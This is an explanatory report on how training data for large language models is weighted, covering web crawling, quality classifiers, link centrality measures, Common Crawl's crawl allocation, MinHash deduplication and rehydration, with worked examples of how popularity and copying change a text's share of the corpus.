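# Popularity and Credibility as Signals for Weighting AI Training Data

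## How training data is weighted, and what popularity and credibility mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of documents that now contains trillions of words, most of them from the public web. Developers include some web pages several times, many once, and most not at all. Data weighting means setting how many times each page is included, whether deliberately or not.

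Two kinds of evidence about a page could guide the weighting. A popularity signal measures how much attention a text or site receives, in links, copies, likes, votes or stars. A credibility signal is evidence about whether a text or its source deserves belief, such as a journal's retraction notice, an expert's rating of a news outlet, or a later study that cites a paper to dispute it. Popularity can affect the weighting even if no developer chose to use it, because a page that many people link to, copy or share is easier for a crawler to find and more likely to appear in the data more than once.

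### Next-word training and a document's share

Training software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these conditional probabilities. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens which really do come next become more probable. The quantity it minimises, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out for a run of T tokens, is the loss

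L = −(1/T) · Σ log P(xₜ | all tokens before xₜ)

This expression has no term for truth, so true and false sentences affect the model in the same way, through how badly it predicts them. The expression also averages over tokens rather than documents, so a long document counts for more than a short one.

Write w(d) for the weight of a document d, meaning how often training samples it relative to other documents, and ℓ(d) for its length in tokens. The share of the training text that d receives is then

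share(d) = w(d) · ℓ(d) / Σ w(d′) · ℓ(d′)

where the sum runs over every document d′ in the collection. A weight of zero removes the document. Only the proportions between weights matter, since doubling all of them leaves every share where it was. A 2,000-token article with weight 1 and a 500-token post with weight 4 receive equal shares. The loss on the whole corpus is the average of the losses on the single documents, each counted in proportion to its share.

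Setting w(d) = 1 for every document gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most text, so it is not neutral. It also depends on what counts as one document. If forty newspapers print the same agency report and the corpus keeps all forty, the report in effect has a weight of 40. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the report on a small model with an openly documented training run, describes a mixture about as even as developers make them, in which training runs through every source at the same rate. Yet the model's developers kept only the quarter or so of one web source, FineWeb-Edu, that an automatic grader had scored 3 or higher for educational value. They also did not remove the overlap between FineWeb-Edu and their other large web source, so without anyone deciding it, a page in both has twice the weight of a page in only one.

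### Where weights arise

Crawling, filtering, deduplication and the mixing of sources determine how training data is weighted, and their order varies between pipelines. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for most of these steps, which makes it a good running example.

**Crawling.** A crawler follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases regular snapshots of the web. It uses centrality, a score for how well links connect a website to other sites, to help choose what to fetch. The Olmo developers took 104 snapshots, ending in December 2024. A page in fifty snapshots starts out with fifty copies, and a page in none has w(d) = 0. For academic PDFs, the same developers ran their own crawler, which started mainly from academic sites and paper repositories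 and respected paywalls. Such a crawler misses any journal article without a free copy, however good the article is.

**Filtering.** Simple rules then removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages in languages other than English. This cut the Olmo collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, so about 85 per cent of the documents were given zero weight before any software had assessed what they argued. Most pipelines add a quality classifier, a model that scores text by its predicted usefulness for training. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method, in which developers pick a set of documents they regard as high-quality and train a classifier to distinguish them from ordinary web text. The classifier then gives each new document a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to the chosen set,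 so the scores depend heavily on which documents the developers picked. For Olmo 3, this set consisted of instruction-and-answer data, chatbot conversations and a collection of plain-language explanations called ELI5.

**Deduplication.** Software finds identical or nearly identical documents and keeps one copy. Exact copies made up 67 per cent of the filtered Olmo collection. Removing near-copies as well left 9.7 billion of 38.7 billion documents, so about three in four were repeats. This stage removes most of the extra weight that documents gain from being copied, and the forty printings of the agency report are reduced to one. Some developers restore part of that weight. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) records how many copies each document had and uses the count to repeat some documents up to ten times, a step called "rehydration".

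**Mixing.** The remaining data is divided into sources, such as web pages, code, encyclopaedias and papers, and developers decide how many passes training makes through each. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, publish the number of passes for each source for their model Soofi S. They multiply a source's size by its passes and call the product its effective tokens, which is w(d) · ℓ(d) summed over the source. One high-quality tier of web text holds 613.7 billion tokens, so three passes supply 1,841 billion, or 8 per cent of the pool for the main training phase. The medium-quality tier of the same release holds 2,201 billion tokens, more than three times as many, but gets zero passes.

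### WebText, GPT-3 and current practice

An early and influential use of popularity as a weight was WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Radford and colleagues had found much of Common Crawl unintelligible and wanted pages that people had already filtered, but paying people to filter the web would have been too expensive. Instead, they collected every outbound link on the discussion site Reddit that had received at least 3 karma, a score based on users' votes. They took this as a sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". After deduplication and cleaning, the 45 million links yielded slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The team removed Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it, and the overlap would have made the results harder to interpret.

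In the notation above, w(d) was 1 for a page that met the threshold and 0 for the rest. Votes determined only whether a page was included, so a page with 3 karma weighed as much as one with 30,000.

A year later, GPT-3's training data combined an enlarged version of this corpus with four other sources. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the size of each source, its share of training and the number of passes over it during a run of 300 billion tokens. The middle column below is calculated from the sizes.

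| Source | Tokens available | Share if every weight were 1 | Share in training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

A token of Wikipedia thus had nearly eight times the weight of a token of Common Crawl. The developers explained that they sampled more often from the sources they viewed as higher-quality and accepted a little overfitting in return. The published figures for WebText2 are inconsistent. Its 22 per cent share of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion, or about 3.5 passes through the dataset, but the published number is 2.9, and rounding cannot explain the difference. On either figure, WebText2, which contains text that Reddit users had voted for, received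 roughly five times the share its size would have given it.

Current pipelines follow the same principle but have changed most of the details. Wikipedia is no longer the most heavily weighted source in the main mixture. *Olmo 3* lists 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. The main mix uses 2.51 billion of them, which is about two thirds of one pass and 0.04 per cent of the total. Code gets about three passes and mathematical web pages about four and a half. Wikipedia's demotion is smaller than these figures suggest, because developers now also choose when a text appears in training, which the share formula does not record. The later, much smaller stage of Olmo training draws 3 per cent of its tokens from questions and answers that a model wrote from Wikipedia passages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a model from the chip company Nvidia, describes using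 mainly high-quality sources for the last 6 per cent of training and gives Wikipedia as the example.

Developers now also choose much of the mixture by experiment. The Olmo developers trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, measured how well each one predicted the answers to benchmark questions, and fitted a statistical model to find the mixture with the best expected result. Within a topic, a page's weight then rises with the classifier's score. Their example curve drops the bottom 40 per cent of pages and includes the top 5 per cent seven times. Developers disagree about how strongly to favour high-scoring text. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a strict, hand-designed mixture that repeated its best subsets too much, after which the developers let in a wider range of web text and automated the mixing. Soofi S gives medium-quality web text no weight, whereas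 *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) still includes it.

The Reddit vote has not gone away either. The same Nvidia mixture includes OpenWebText, a public recreation of WebText, along with Reddit data.

### Popularity, quality, credibility and truth

In most of this work, a text's "quality" means that training on it raises benchmark scores, or that a classifier predicts it will. Quality in this sense is a reasonable goal, but it differs from credibility, and both differ from truth.

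*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) shows that a change in style can raise a document's quality score even when the content stays the same. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. Three widely used classifiers all scored the rewritten pages higher. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, on a scale of 0 to 5, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 5 to 7 per cent of the rewritten pages passed the common cut-off of 3 although the originals had scored 2 or less. For these pages, an encyclopaedic tone was enough to change their weight from zero to one, though it made them no more accurate. The percentages are approximate because, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge, the rewriting model will have made some mistakes.

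Some developers do consider accuracy when grading training data. *Gaperon* (2025), on a family of English-French models, describes a grader whose criteria include factual reliability and the use of credible sources, but it combines all its criteria into a single label of low, medium or high quality. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scores factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure separately, and its main filter keeps only material above the median on all three. Separate scores record accuracy more clearly, but in both cases a model judges it by reading the text, which mostly shows whether the text sounds right.

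Suppose a respected journal publishes a clearly written medical study whose findings are false because the data were invented. A quality classifier will probably score it highly. Its credibility is also high, because the evidence a reader could consult (the journal, the peer review, the respectful citations) supports it. Two years later, the journal discovers the fraud and retracts the study. Its credibility collapses, but its classifier score stays the same because the text hasn't changed. The findings are as false as they were before the retraction. The study's popularity may have risen, because scandals attract links. By contrast, a correct answer to an obscure technical question, posted anonymously on a forum that nobody links to, is true but has a low quality score, low credibility and low popularity.

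Credibility is the best available evidence of truth, though it can be wrong. Popularity is evidence of attention. Whether it is also evidence of truth has to be tested, and the results may differ for links, copies and likes.

### What the worry about popularity requires

The concern that popular but poor material distorts language models rests on a chain of three claims:

1. Attention favours flawed content, so that false, misleading or shoddy texts attract more links, copies or reactions than sound ones.
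2. Attention raises a text's share of the training corpus.
3. A larger share changes what the model believes, in the sense of which statements it treats as likely and repeats when asked, or changes what it can do.

Under the share formula, weighting multiplies a group of documents' share of the training data by the group's average weight divided by the whole collection's average weight, with longer documents counting for more in both averages. Wikipedia averaged 3.4 passes in GPT-3's training while the whole collection averaged 0.6, so Wikipedia's share rose nearly sixfold. Documents with a certain flaw also gain share if and only if their average weight exceeds the collection's.

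Weighting by attention therefore does not necessarily lead a model to give false answers. If attention is unrelated to flaws, weighting by it leaves the flawed share of the corpus about the same. If attention favours sound material, popularity is a useful filter, which was the assumption behind WebText. If deduplication reduces ten thousand copies of a viral hoax to one, the hoax's popularity has little effect on its share of the corpus. Even when flawed documents do gain a larger share, the only guaranteed effect is that the model's errors in predicting them count for more in the loss. Whether the model then gives false answers may depend on how much other material in the corpus covers the same subject, and on whether the model learns to tell from context that a claim comes from an unreliable kind of page.

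## Links between sites as a signal for what to collect and keep

Links affect a training corpus earlier than any other popularity signal. A crawler finds pages by following links, and Common Crawl also uses links to decide how many pages to take from each site, before any filter or classifier runs. This approach treats a link as a small endorsement, so a site with many links pointing to it, or a few from well-connected sites, probably deserves attention. Search engines have relied on this reasoning since the 1990s. Choosing text to train a model is a different task, and several research groups have now tested whether well-linked sites are good sources for it.

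### Three measures of centrality

In a web graph, each host is a point, and a link from one host to another is an arrow. A centrality measure reduces a host's position in the graph to one number.

Harmonic centrality adds up how close a host v is to all the others. Common Crawl, which publishes the scores with each release of its web graph, gives the formula

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), summed over every other host u

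where d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest route between the two. A host one link away adds 1, a host two links away adds ½, and a host with no route adds nothing.

PageRank, the measure that Google's search engine started from, depends on who does the linking:

PR(v) = Σ PR(u)/L(u), summed over the hosts u that link to v

L(u) is the number of links leaving u. A link counts for more if it comes from a high-scoring host and for less if that host links to many others. Versions used in practice add a small correction for hosts with no outgoing links.

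Betweenness measures how often a host lies on the way from one place to another. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, use it to select training data and define it as

B(v) = Σ σ(s,t | v)/σ(s,t), summed over all pairs of other hosts s and t

where σ(s,t) counts the shortest routes from s to t and σ(s,t | v) counts those that pass through v.

The three can disagree even on a tiny graph. Suppose A, B and C are cooking sites that all link to one another, and E, F and G are astronomy sites that do the same. D, a general magazine, exchanges links with C and E. Every link runs both ways to keep the sums simple. The last column counts each pair of hosts once.

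| Host | Neighbours | Harmonic centrality | PageRank | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, F, G | 2 | 3.33 | 0.125 | 0 |
| C, E | 3 | 4.17 | 0.188 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 4.00 | 0.125 | 9 |

D has only two neighbours, so its PageRank is no higher than A's. But it has the highest betweenness, because all nine shortest routes between a cooking site and an astronomy site pass through it. D is a close second on harmonic centrality. It is one link from C and E and two from each of the other four sites, so its score is 2 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 4.

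On the real web, most links run one way, and a site rises in the ranking through links that point to it. Burns (2026) says in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking* that one link from a site deep in the web's core could raise harmonic centrality more than dozens from isolated sites. In the example, a new host with a single link from C is one step from C, two from A, B and D, three from E, and four from F and G, for a score of 3.33. A new host with links from three sites that nobody links to scores only 3. Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality to PageRank partly because spammers can inflate PageRank by building clusters of sites that link to each other.

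### How Common Crawl allocates its crawl

*Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of slides by the archive's crawl engineer, describes how the crawler chooses which addresses to visit. A monthly crawl held about 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses. The crawler used PageRank from 2008 to 2012, then relied on lists donated by the search engine blekko, and has used harmonic centrality since 2017. Staff compute the ranks from three monthly crawls and use them to steer the next three.

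A domain's rank sets the maximum number of addresses the crawler will take from it. (A domain can contain many hosts, as wikipedia.org contains en.wikipedia.org.) In 2022 the crawler could take up to 35 million addresses from each of the most central domains, and up to 1,000 from each domain that ranked below 64 million or had not yet been seen. Limits for the domains in between followed a logarithmic scale.

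Actual crawls are less lopsided than the ceilings. The crawler follows site owners' instructions about what it may fetch, which excludes much of social media, and it waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host. Common Crawl warns in its crawl statistics that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented for these reasons.

Centrality also helps catch spam. In October 2017 the crawler collected 56 million pages, 1.5 per cent of that crawl, from a cluster of spam sites. Staff now look for low-ranked domains with implausibly many subdomains. One suspected spam domain in Nagel's slides ranked about 34 millionth and had nearly a million subdomains, whereas the blogging service blogspot.com, with over 5 million, ranked 24th.

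Burns concludes from this that more central sites get crawled more often, appear in more monthly archives, and so make up more of the training data. Site owners have begun to act on this conclusion, and marketing consultants now track their clients' harmonic centrality. The last step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because deduplication removes most of the weight that repeated captures add. The weight that remains comes from depth, the number of different pages the crawler took from a site.

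For years nobody could say whether this allocation was good. In *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, Behrendt (2022) raised the issue of gaps on the archive's mailing list. Nagel replied that he felt unable to judge whether the harmonic ranks were better or worse than other public rankings of sites. He used them because only the top million sites in the others were public, and the crawler needed ranks for far more.

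### Centrality against quality classifiers

In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) of the Common Crawl Foundation scored about 3 million pages from 532,628 hosts with ten classifiers. Six predict a page's general usefulness for training, which is again what "quality" means here, and four detect topics such as science or medicine.

Ranking hosts can help only if pages from the same host resemble each other. To measure this, Ostendorff split the variance of the page scores into a part between hosts and a part within them:

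between-host share = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

Across the ten classifiers, the share of variation in page scores that lies between hosts ranged from 0.43 to 0.62. A share of 1 would mean that all pages on a host score alike, and a share of 0 that knowing the host does not help predict a page's score. Since about half the variation lies between hosts, a good way of ranking them would be useful.

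Host centrality was a poor guide to which pages to collect in a crawl simulated by Ostendorff. The crawler could fetch only 10 per cent of the pages and took hosts in a set order until it reached that limit. Taking the most central hosts first collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as a random order, depending on the classifier. An "oracle" ordering, which used each host's actual share of high-scoring pages, collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many as the random order. PageRank did about as badly as harmonic centrality. Centrality ordering also reached only 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .org), compared with 422 for the random order.

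In a related simulation of how deeply to crawl each host, sampling a few pages first came close to the oracle. The crawler fetched three pages from every host, scored them, and used the rest of its budget on the hosts with the best samples. This yielded up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth, though the advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the budget grew. Crawling central hosts more deeply, which is roughly what Common Crawl does, barely beat equal depth. All these simulations reused pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so they don't show how a live crawler would perform.

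Ostendorff then compared two measures for 5.65 million hosts in the actual crawl. These were coverage, the share of a host's known addresses that the crawler had fetched, and quality density, the share of its fetched pages that a filter called GneissWeb had kept. The rank correlation was −0.08, on a scale where 1 means the two always rise together and 0 means they have no such tendency. It was between −0.06 and −0.15 in each of six crawls from 2021 to 2024. Assuming that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones, Ostendorff estimates that a single crawl missed 58 million high-quality pages, many of them at news publishers and scholarly repositories.

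That estimate is rough. Some of the missing pages may be in other monthly archives, since the crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). Coverage is also a proportion, so a huge central site can have an enormous budget and still have low coverage. The −0.08 therefore reflects the whole crawl policy and does not directly test centrality. It is also not evidence of a fault by Common Crawl's own standards. As Baack (2024) describes in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, the organisation was founded years before anyone trained chatbots on its data, to give small companies and researchers the kind of web data that only large search engines had.

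### A correlation that changes sign

One of the ten classifiers comes from DCLM (DataComp-LM), a public test bed for comparing training datasets, and was trained on English examples to recognize good text. Its scores had a correlation of −0.083 with harmonic centrality across all hosts, which made centrality look like a sign of lower quality. But the correlation was positive within each language group, at +0.064 among English hosts and +0.017 among non-English hosts.

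Central hosts can score higher than peripheral ones within each language but lower overall, because language affects both centrality and classifier score. The DCLM classifier gives non-English hosts far higher scores than English ones, with medians of 0.29 and 0.0005, and the web's most central hosts are disproportionately English. As an invented example, suppose central English hosts score 0.02 and peripheral ones 0.01, while central non-English hosts score 0.31 and peripheral ones 0.30. If 70 per cent of central hosts are English but only 30 per cent of peripheral hosts are, the central hosts average 0.107 and the peripheral hosts 0.213.

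The high scores for non-English pages probably come from applying an English classifier to other languages. Nvidia's Nemotron quality classifier has the opposite bias and favours English hosts. For a developer who keeps only English text, the relevant correlations are those within English, which run from +0.06 to +0.24 for Ostendorff's ten classifiers. Even the highest accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in rank. Noise is not the main reason the correlations are small, since Ostendorff calculates that a perfect signal could still reach about 0.9 with about five pages per host.

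The same masking may explain an older negative result. Ostendorff recounts that the DCLM developers sorted documents into five groups by PageRank and found that no group beat a random sample. He found that PageRank rises with quality among hosts that share a top-level domain, but that this pattern disappears when all hosts are pooled. Ranking hosts separately within each language or domain might therefore work somewhat better, but he did not test whether it would improve a crawl.

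### Training models on link-ordered crawls

Classifier scores are only predictions, so the more direct test is to train models on the pages that each crawling order collects. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) ran this test in *CRAW4LLM*, using a stored web graph of 900 million English pages. Each simulated crawler started from 10,000 random addresses and collected 20 million pages. One fetched the pages with the most inbound links first, as a stand-in for PageRank, and another chose pages at random. The third, Craw4LLM, scored every page it discovered with the DCLM classifier and followed links from the highest-scoring ones.

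The team then trained a model with 411 million parameters on each collection and tested it on 23 tasks. They compared the results with those of an oracle model, trained on pages drawn from the tenth of the entire graph that the classifier scored highest. The crawl that preferred pages with many inbound links reached 69.5 per cent of the oracle's performance, which was worse than the random crawl's 78.1 per cent. Craw4LLM reached 95.3 per cent.

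Real pipelines filter pages after crawling, which weakens this result. When the crawlers collected twice as many pages and the classifier kept the better half, the inbound-link crawl rose to 83.3 per cent and the random one to 87.7. Yu and colleagues also report scores on 23 tasks for crawls of four times the needed size. The random crawl's average lead in plain accuracy was 1.4 percentage points with no surplus pages and only about 0.2 at four times the needed size. A developer who discards nine pages in ten may thus lose little from a poor crawling order, apart from the effort of fetching the discarded pages.

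Two features of the experiment favour Craw4LLM. The same classifier guides the crawler and defines the oracle, and the crawler has to fetch a page before it can score it. Yu and colleagues report that it matched the inbound-link crawler's performance with 21 per cent as many pages, but the figure is 48 per cent if one counts every page it fetched. They also trained each model only once, so small differences may be chance, though this matters little for a gap as wide as the one between 69.5 and 95.3.

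### Mixing central and peripheral hosts

Badoni and colleagues studied whether a developer who has already collected pages should keep those from central hosts. Their method, WebGraphMix, assigns each document the centrality of its host in a Common Crawl graph of 13.9 million hosts and 440 million links. They tested betweenness centrality and Katz centrality, which counts all routes to a host and discounts the longer ones. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each, changing only which documents were included, and averaged accuracy over the 23 tasks of the DCLM benchmark.

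| Documents selected | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Most central hosts, by Katz centrality | 39.2 |
| Most central hosts, by betweenness | 39.4 |
| Most central hosts, by "PageRank" | 39.6 |
| Random | 39.8 |
| Most peripheral hosts, by betweenness | 40.0 |
| Most peripheral hosts, by Katz centrality | 40.5 |
| Half central, half peripheral, by betweenness | 41.4 |
| Highest scores from the DCLM quality classifier | 42.3 |
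| Half central, half peripheral, combined with the classifier | 43.8 |

The "PageRank" row uses eigenvector centrality, a closely related measure that takes less computation. The team tested it only for picking the most central hosts, and all three measures did slightly worse than random selection when used that way. The improvement came from combining the most and least central hosts, so the results don't show that betweenness works and PageRank fails.

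The gain over random selection is also less certain than the table suggests. Badoni and colleagues give one score for each setting, without a margin of error, and 41.4 was the best of six mixtures, the lowest of which scored 39.5. More than half of the gain comes from three of the 23 tasks: a multiple-choice test of common sense, a bracket-matching exercise and a set of law-school logic puzzles. With smaller models of about 400 million parameters, the best mixture beat random selection by 0.1 points. The combination with the classifier has better support, because all 18 versions that the team tried at the larger scale beat the classifier alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. But all 18 were compared with the same single run of the classifier alone, so an unusually low score in that run would have made all of them look good.

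#### Why peripheral hosts helped with facts

On the six tasks in the benchmark's science and factual knowledge group, random selection averaged 34.2 per cent. Selecting peripheral hosts raised the average to 35.4 when centrality was measured by betweenness and 35.3 when it was measured by Katz centrality, while selecting central hosts gave 33.9 and 34.4. The group oddly includes the law-school logic puzzles, but peripheral hosts still score higher than random selection without them, by 0.8 and 1.4 points.

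Badoni and colleagues suggest that peripheral hosts contain specialised, "long-tail" information that appears in few other places. Their examples include a Stockholm company that produces dance films and a firm that deals with one set of financial rules. A random sample will contain a famous fact many times, but it can easily miss one that appears on only a few small sites. Giving more of the token budget to small sites then adds facts that would otherwise be missing from the training data.

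Judging by the trivia scores, training on pages from central hosts also does some harm. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the model trained on random pages got 15.3 per cent right. Peripheral hosts gave about the same, 14.5 and 16.5 per cent, but central hosts gave only 10.1 and 12.0. The ten hosts with the highest betweenness may help explain why. They include Facebook, Google, YouTube and the English Wikipedia, but also toptohigh.com and articlement.com, whose sampled pages (a primer on business marketing and a promotion for a Denver shuttle service) read like articles written to attract search traffic. Another is gmpg.org, a small site about a markup format that many blog templates reference automatically. Common Crawl's graph counts links to images, fonts and scripts as well as ordinary links, so a host can become central without any reader having recommended it.

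### Links as votes and links as paths

Counting links as votes is a weak guide to which pages will be useful for training. In Ostendorff's simulations, ordering by centrality helped little, and with one classifier it did worse than random choice. In both sets of training experiments, models trained on the most linked pages or hosts did worse than models trained on random ones, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. Two of the three studies use the DCLM classifier to judge or select pages, so they are not fully independent, but the result also holds for classifiers whose ratings differ from DCLM's.

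Links were more useful for finding good text. Yu and colleagues found that high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages, so their crawler could find good text by following links from pages that already scored well. The number of links to a page mattered less than which pages they came from. TrustRank builds on a similar idea by spreading trust through links from a hand-picked set of reputable sites, as do newer attempts to predict credibility from the link graph. Ostendorff leaves open the possibility that central hosts are good places to discover new sites, even if their own pages are unremarkable.

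Replacing centrality with a classifier also has a drawback. A crawler that crawls a site deeply only when its first pages score well will collect less of whatever the classifier undervalues, including whole languages and regions, and later corrections can't recover pages that were never fetched.

These experiments settle less than they seem to about whether popular material distorts models. They show that heavily linked text is no more useful on benchmarks than other text, and sometimes less. None of them checked whether pages on central hosts are more often false or sensational than pages elsewhere. The closest measure is the trivia and science questions, which test whether a model has learned well-established facts, but a page can help with those and still mislead readers about something else.

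## Copies and repetition: how often a text or claim appears

Links influence which pages a crawler finds, but copies affect a corpus more directly because each one adds the same words again. Two later steps determine how much of that extra weight remains in training. Deduplication keeps one copy of each text, and rehydration restores some of the weight that the copies had. Both steps count texts rather than claims, so neither step adjusts for a claim that people repeat in their own words.

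### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find. Software computes a short fingerprint of each document and drops any document whose fingerprint matches an earlier one. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi reduced 48.8 billion documents to 40.2 billion this way for its open model *K2-V2* (2025).

Near-copies take more work. Two sites that print the same press release usually add their own headline, date or closing paragraph, and 40 billion documents form about 800 billion billion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, avoids this by reducing each document to a short list of numbers:

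1. The software puts the text in lower case and strips out punctuation and extra spaces.
2. It lists every run of n consecutive words. Penedo and colleagues use runs of 5 words for FineWeb2, and the K2-V2 developers use 13. A 500-word text contains 496 runs of five words.
3. It passes every run through a hash function, which turns text into a random-looking number that is always the same for the same text. It keeps only the smallest number in the document.
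4. It repeats this with many different hash functions, 112 for FineWeb2 and 128 for K2-V2. The resulting list of smallest numbers is the document's signature.
5. It cuts the signature into groups (14 groups of 8 for FineWeb2) and treats two documents as near-duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one group.
6. It gathers matching documents into clusters, keeps one from each and deletes the rest. The K2-V2 developers preferred newer documents to older ones, and curated sources to Common Crawl.

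The signatures work because they estimate how much two documents overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity:

J(A,B) = number of runs in both A and B / number of runs in A or B

Every run in the two documents has the same chance of receiving the smallest number. The two documents' smallest numbers agree when the winning run is one that both contain, which happens with probability J. All eight numbers in a group agree with probability J⁸, so with FineWeb2's settings

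P(match) = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

The table applies this formula to four altered versions of a 500-word press release.

| Altered version | Similarity to the original | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a 50-word paragraph at the end | 0.91 | over 99.9% |
| Cuts the last quarter | 0.75 | 76% |
| Prints only the first half | 0.50 | 5% |
| Changes one word in ten, evenly spaced | 0.34 | 0.2% |

Changing one word in ten breaks about half of a text's five-word runs, since each changed word falls in five of them. It would break every one of K2-V2's 13-word runs, so the similarity would be zero. A journalist who retells the release in fresh sentences changes far more than one word in ten, so the software treats the retelling as a new document. It treats a translation as new too, and Penedo and colleagues compare documents only within each language.

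### Why some developers restore copies

Full deduplication gives a page that nobody has reprinted the same weight as one that fifty sites chose to republish. Penedo and colleagues point out that many unique pages are junk, so removing copies of other pages raises the junk's share. In *xGen-small Technical Report*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in their own tests at Salesforce that more frequently copied documents are often better for training, though they note that published evidence for this is limited.

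One answer is rehydration, which means removing duplicates and then repeating documents according to chosen weights. *TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) deduplicated 99 Common Crawl snapshots together with 14 other sources, leaving about 5 trillion tokens, which repetition expands to more than 15 trillion. The K2-V2 developers used the same weights for web pages and describe them as rules of thumb informed by small experiments. The last column below gives the total for English web pages in K2-V2's training mix, including versions to which a model had appended questions and answers.

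| Copies found | Weight | Share of K2-V2's training mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23.8% |
| 2 to 5 | 3 | 25.1% |
| Up to 100 | 5 | 23.9% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Over 1,000 | 10 | 0.01% |

The weights rise much more slowly than the number of copies. A text with 5,000 copies gets ten times the weight of a unique one. Even so, pages with 2 to 100 copies make up about twice as much of K2-V2's training text as unique pages do.

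Penedo and colleagues object to giving the largest clusters the highest weight, because they find that the texts in them are generally of lower quality. The K2-V2 developers' own inspection supports this objection. Clusters of 1,000 or more documents mostly contained templates such as disclaimers and terms and conditions, whereas small clusters were often successive versions of one page, such as a staff list updated over the years. But the top weight affects only about one token in 10,000 of K2-V2's mix, so the weights of 3 and 5 matter far more.

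For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues replaced the fixed weights with a rule that adapts to each language. Their filters check simple properties of a text, such as how often it repeats itself and whether it contains common function words. They measured the fraction of documents the filters removed at each cluster size. The size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, sizes with a rate above the overall average get 1, and they interpolate for the sizes between. If the filters removed 50 per cent of documents overall and 20 per cent at the best size, linear interpolation would give a size with a 35 per cent rate a weight of 5.5.

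In French and most other languages the researchers checked, the removal rate was high for unique documents, lower for moderately copied ones and high again for the most copied. Models trained on separate ranges of cluster sizes showed much the same pattern. The researchers then tested rehydration by training a model with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens in each of nine languages. It improved average benchmark scores, even in languages where deduplication had done little or nothing. These scores measure usefulness, and the removal rates that set the weights depend on surface features of the text, so a hoax passes the filters as easily as a correction if both are well formatted.

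Nijkamp and colleagues object to building any such weights into a dataset before release, because later users cannot tell how much of a model's performance comes from repetition. They instead record the counts and choose the weights when they sample the data. They separately record how many Common Crawl snapshots contain a document and how many domains carry it. They also keep several variants from each cluster, so that a heavily weighted document need not appear in identical words every time.

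Measuring spread and persistence separately can distinguish documents that have the same number of copies. A press release that 90 sites print in the same week and a university's course page that turns up in 90 snapshots both have 90 copies, so both get a weight of 5 under the TxT360 scheme. The press release has high spread and low persistence, while the course page has high persistence but only one publisher. The K2-V2 developers call the number of years that a document persists a simple but effective sign of quality. Persistence is also harder to fake quickly than spread, though a false page can stay online for a decade.

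### A press release and its critics

Suppose a company issues a press release with a misleading claim about its product. Ninety sites print the release almost word for word, and ten other sites each publish an independent page that criticises the claim. All the pages are equally long, and nobody copies the critics.

| Stage | Weight of the company's account | Weight of the critics | Company's share |
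|---|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| After deduplication | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| After rehydration with weight 5 | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Deduplication reduces the company's nine-to-one majority to a small minority. Rehydration restores part of the company's advantage. Under FineWeb2's rule, the company's share could be from 9 to 50 per cent, depending on how the filters treat documents with 90 copies.

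If 30 of the 90 sites retell the release in their own words, deduplication reduces the other 60 to one document but leaves all 30 retellings. The company's account then appears in 31 of the 41 remaining documents, or 76 per cent. Rehydrating the 60 copies with weight 5 raises this to 78 per cent. Most of the majority that deduplication was supposed to remove therefore remains when a third of the sites rewrite the text.

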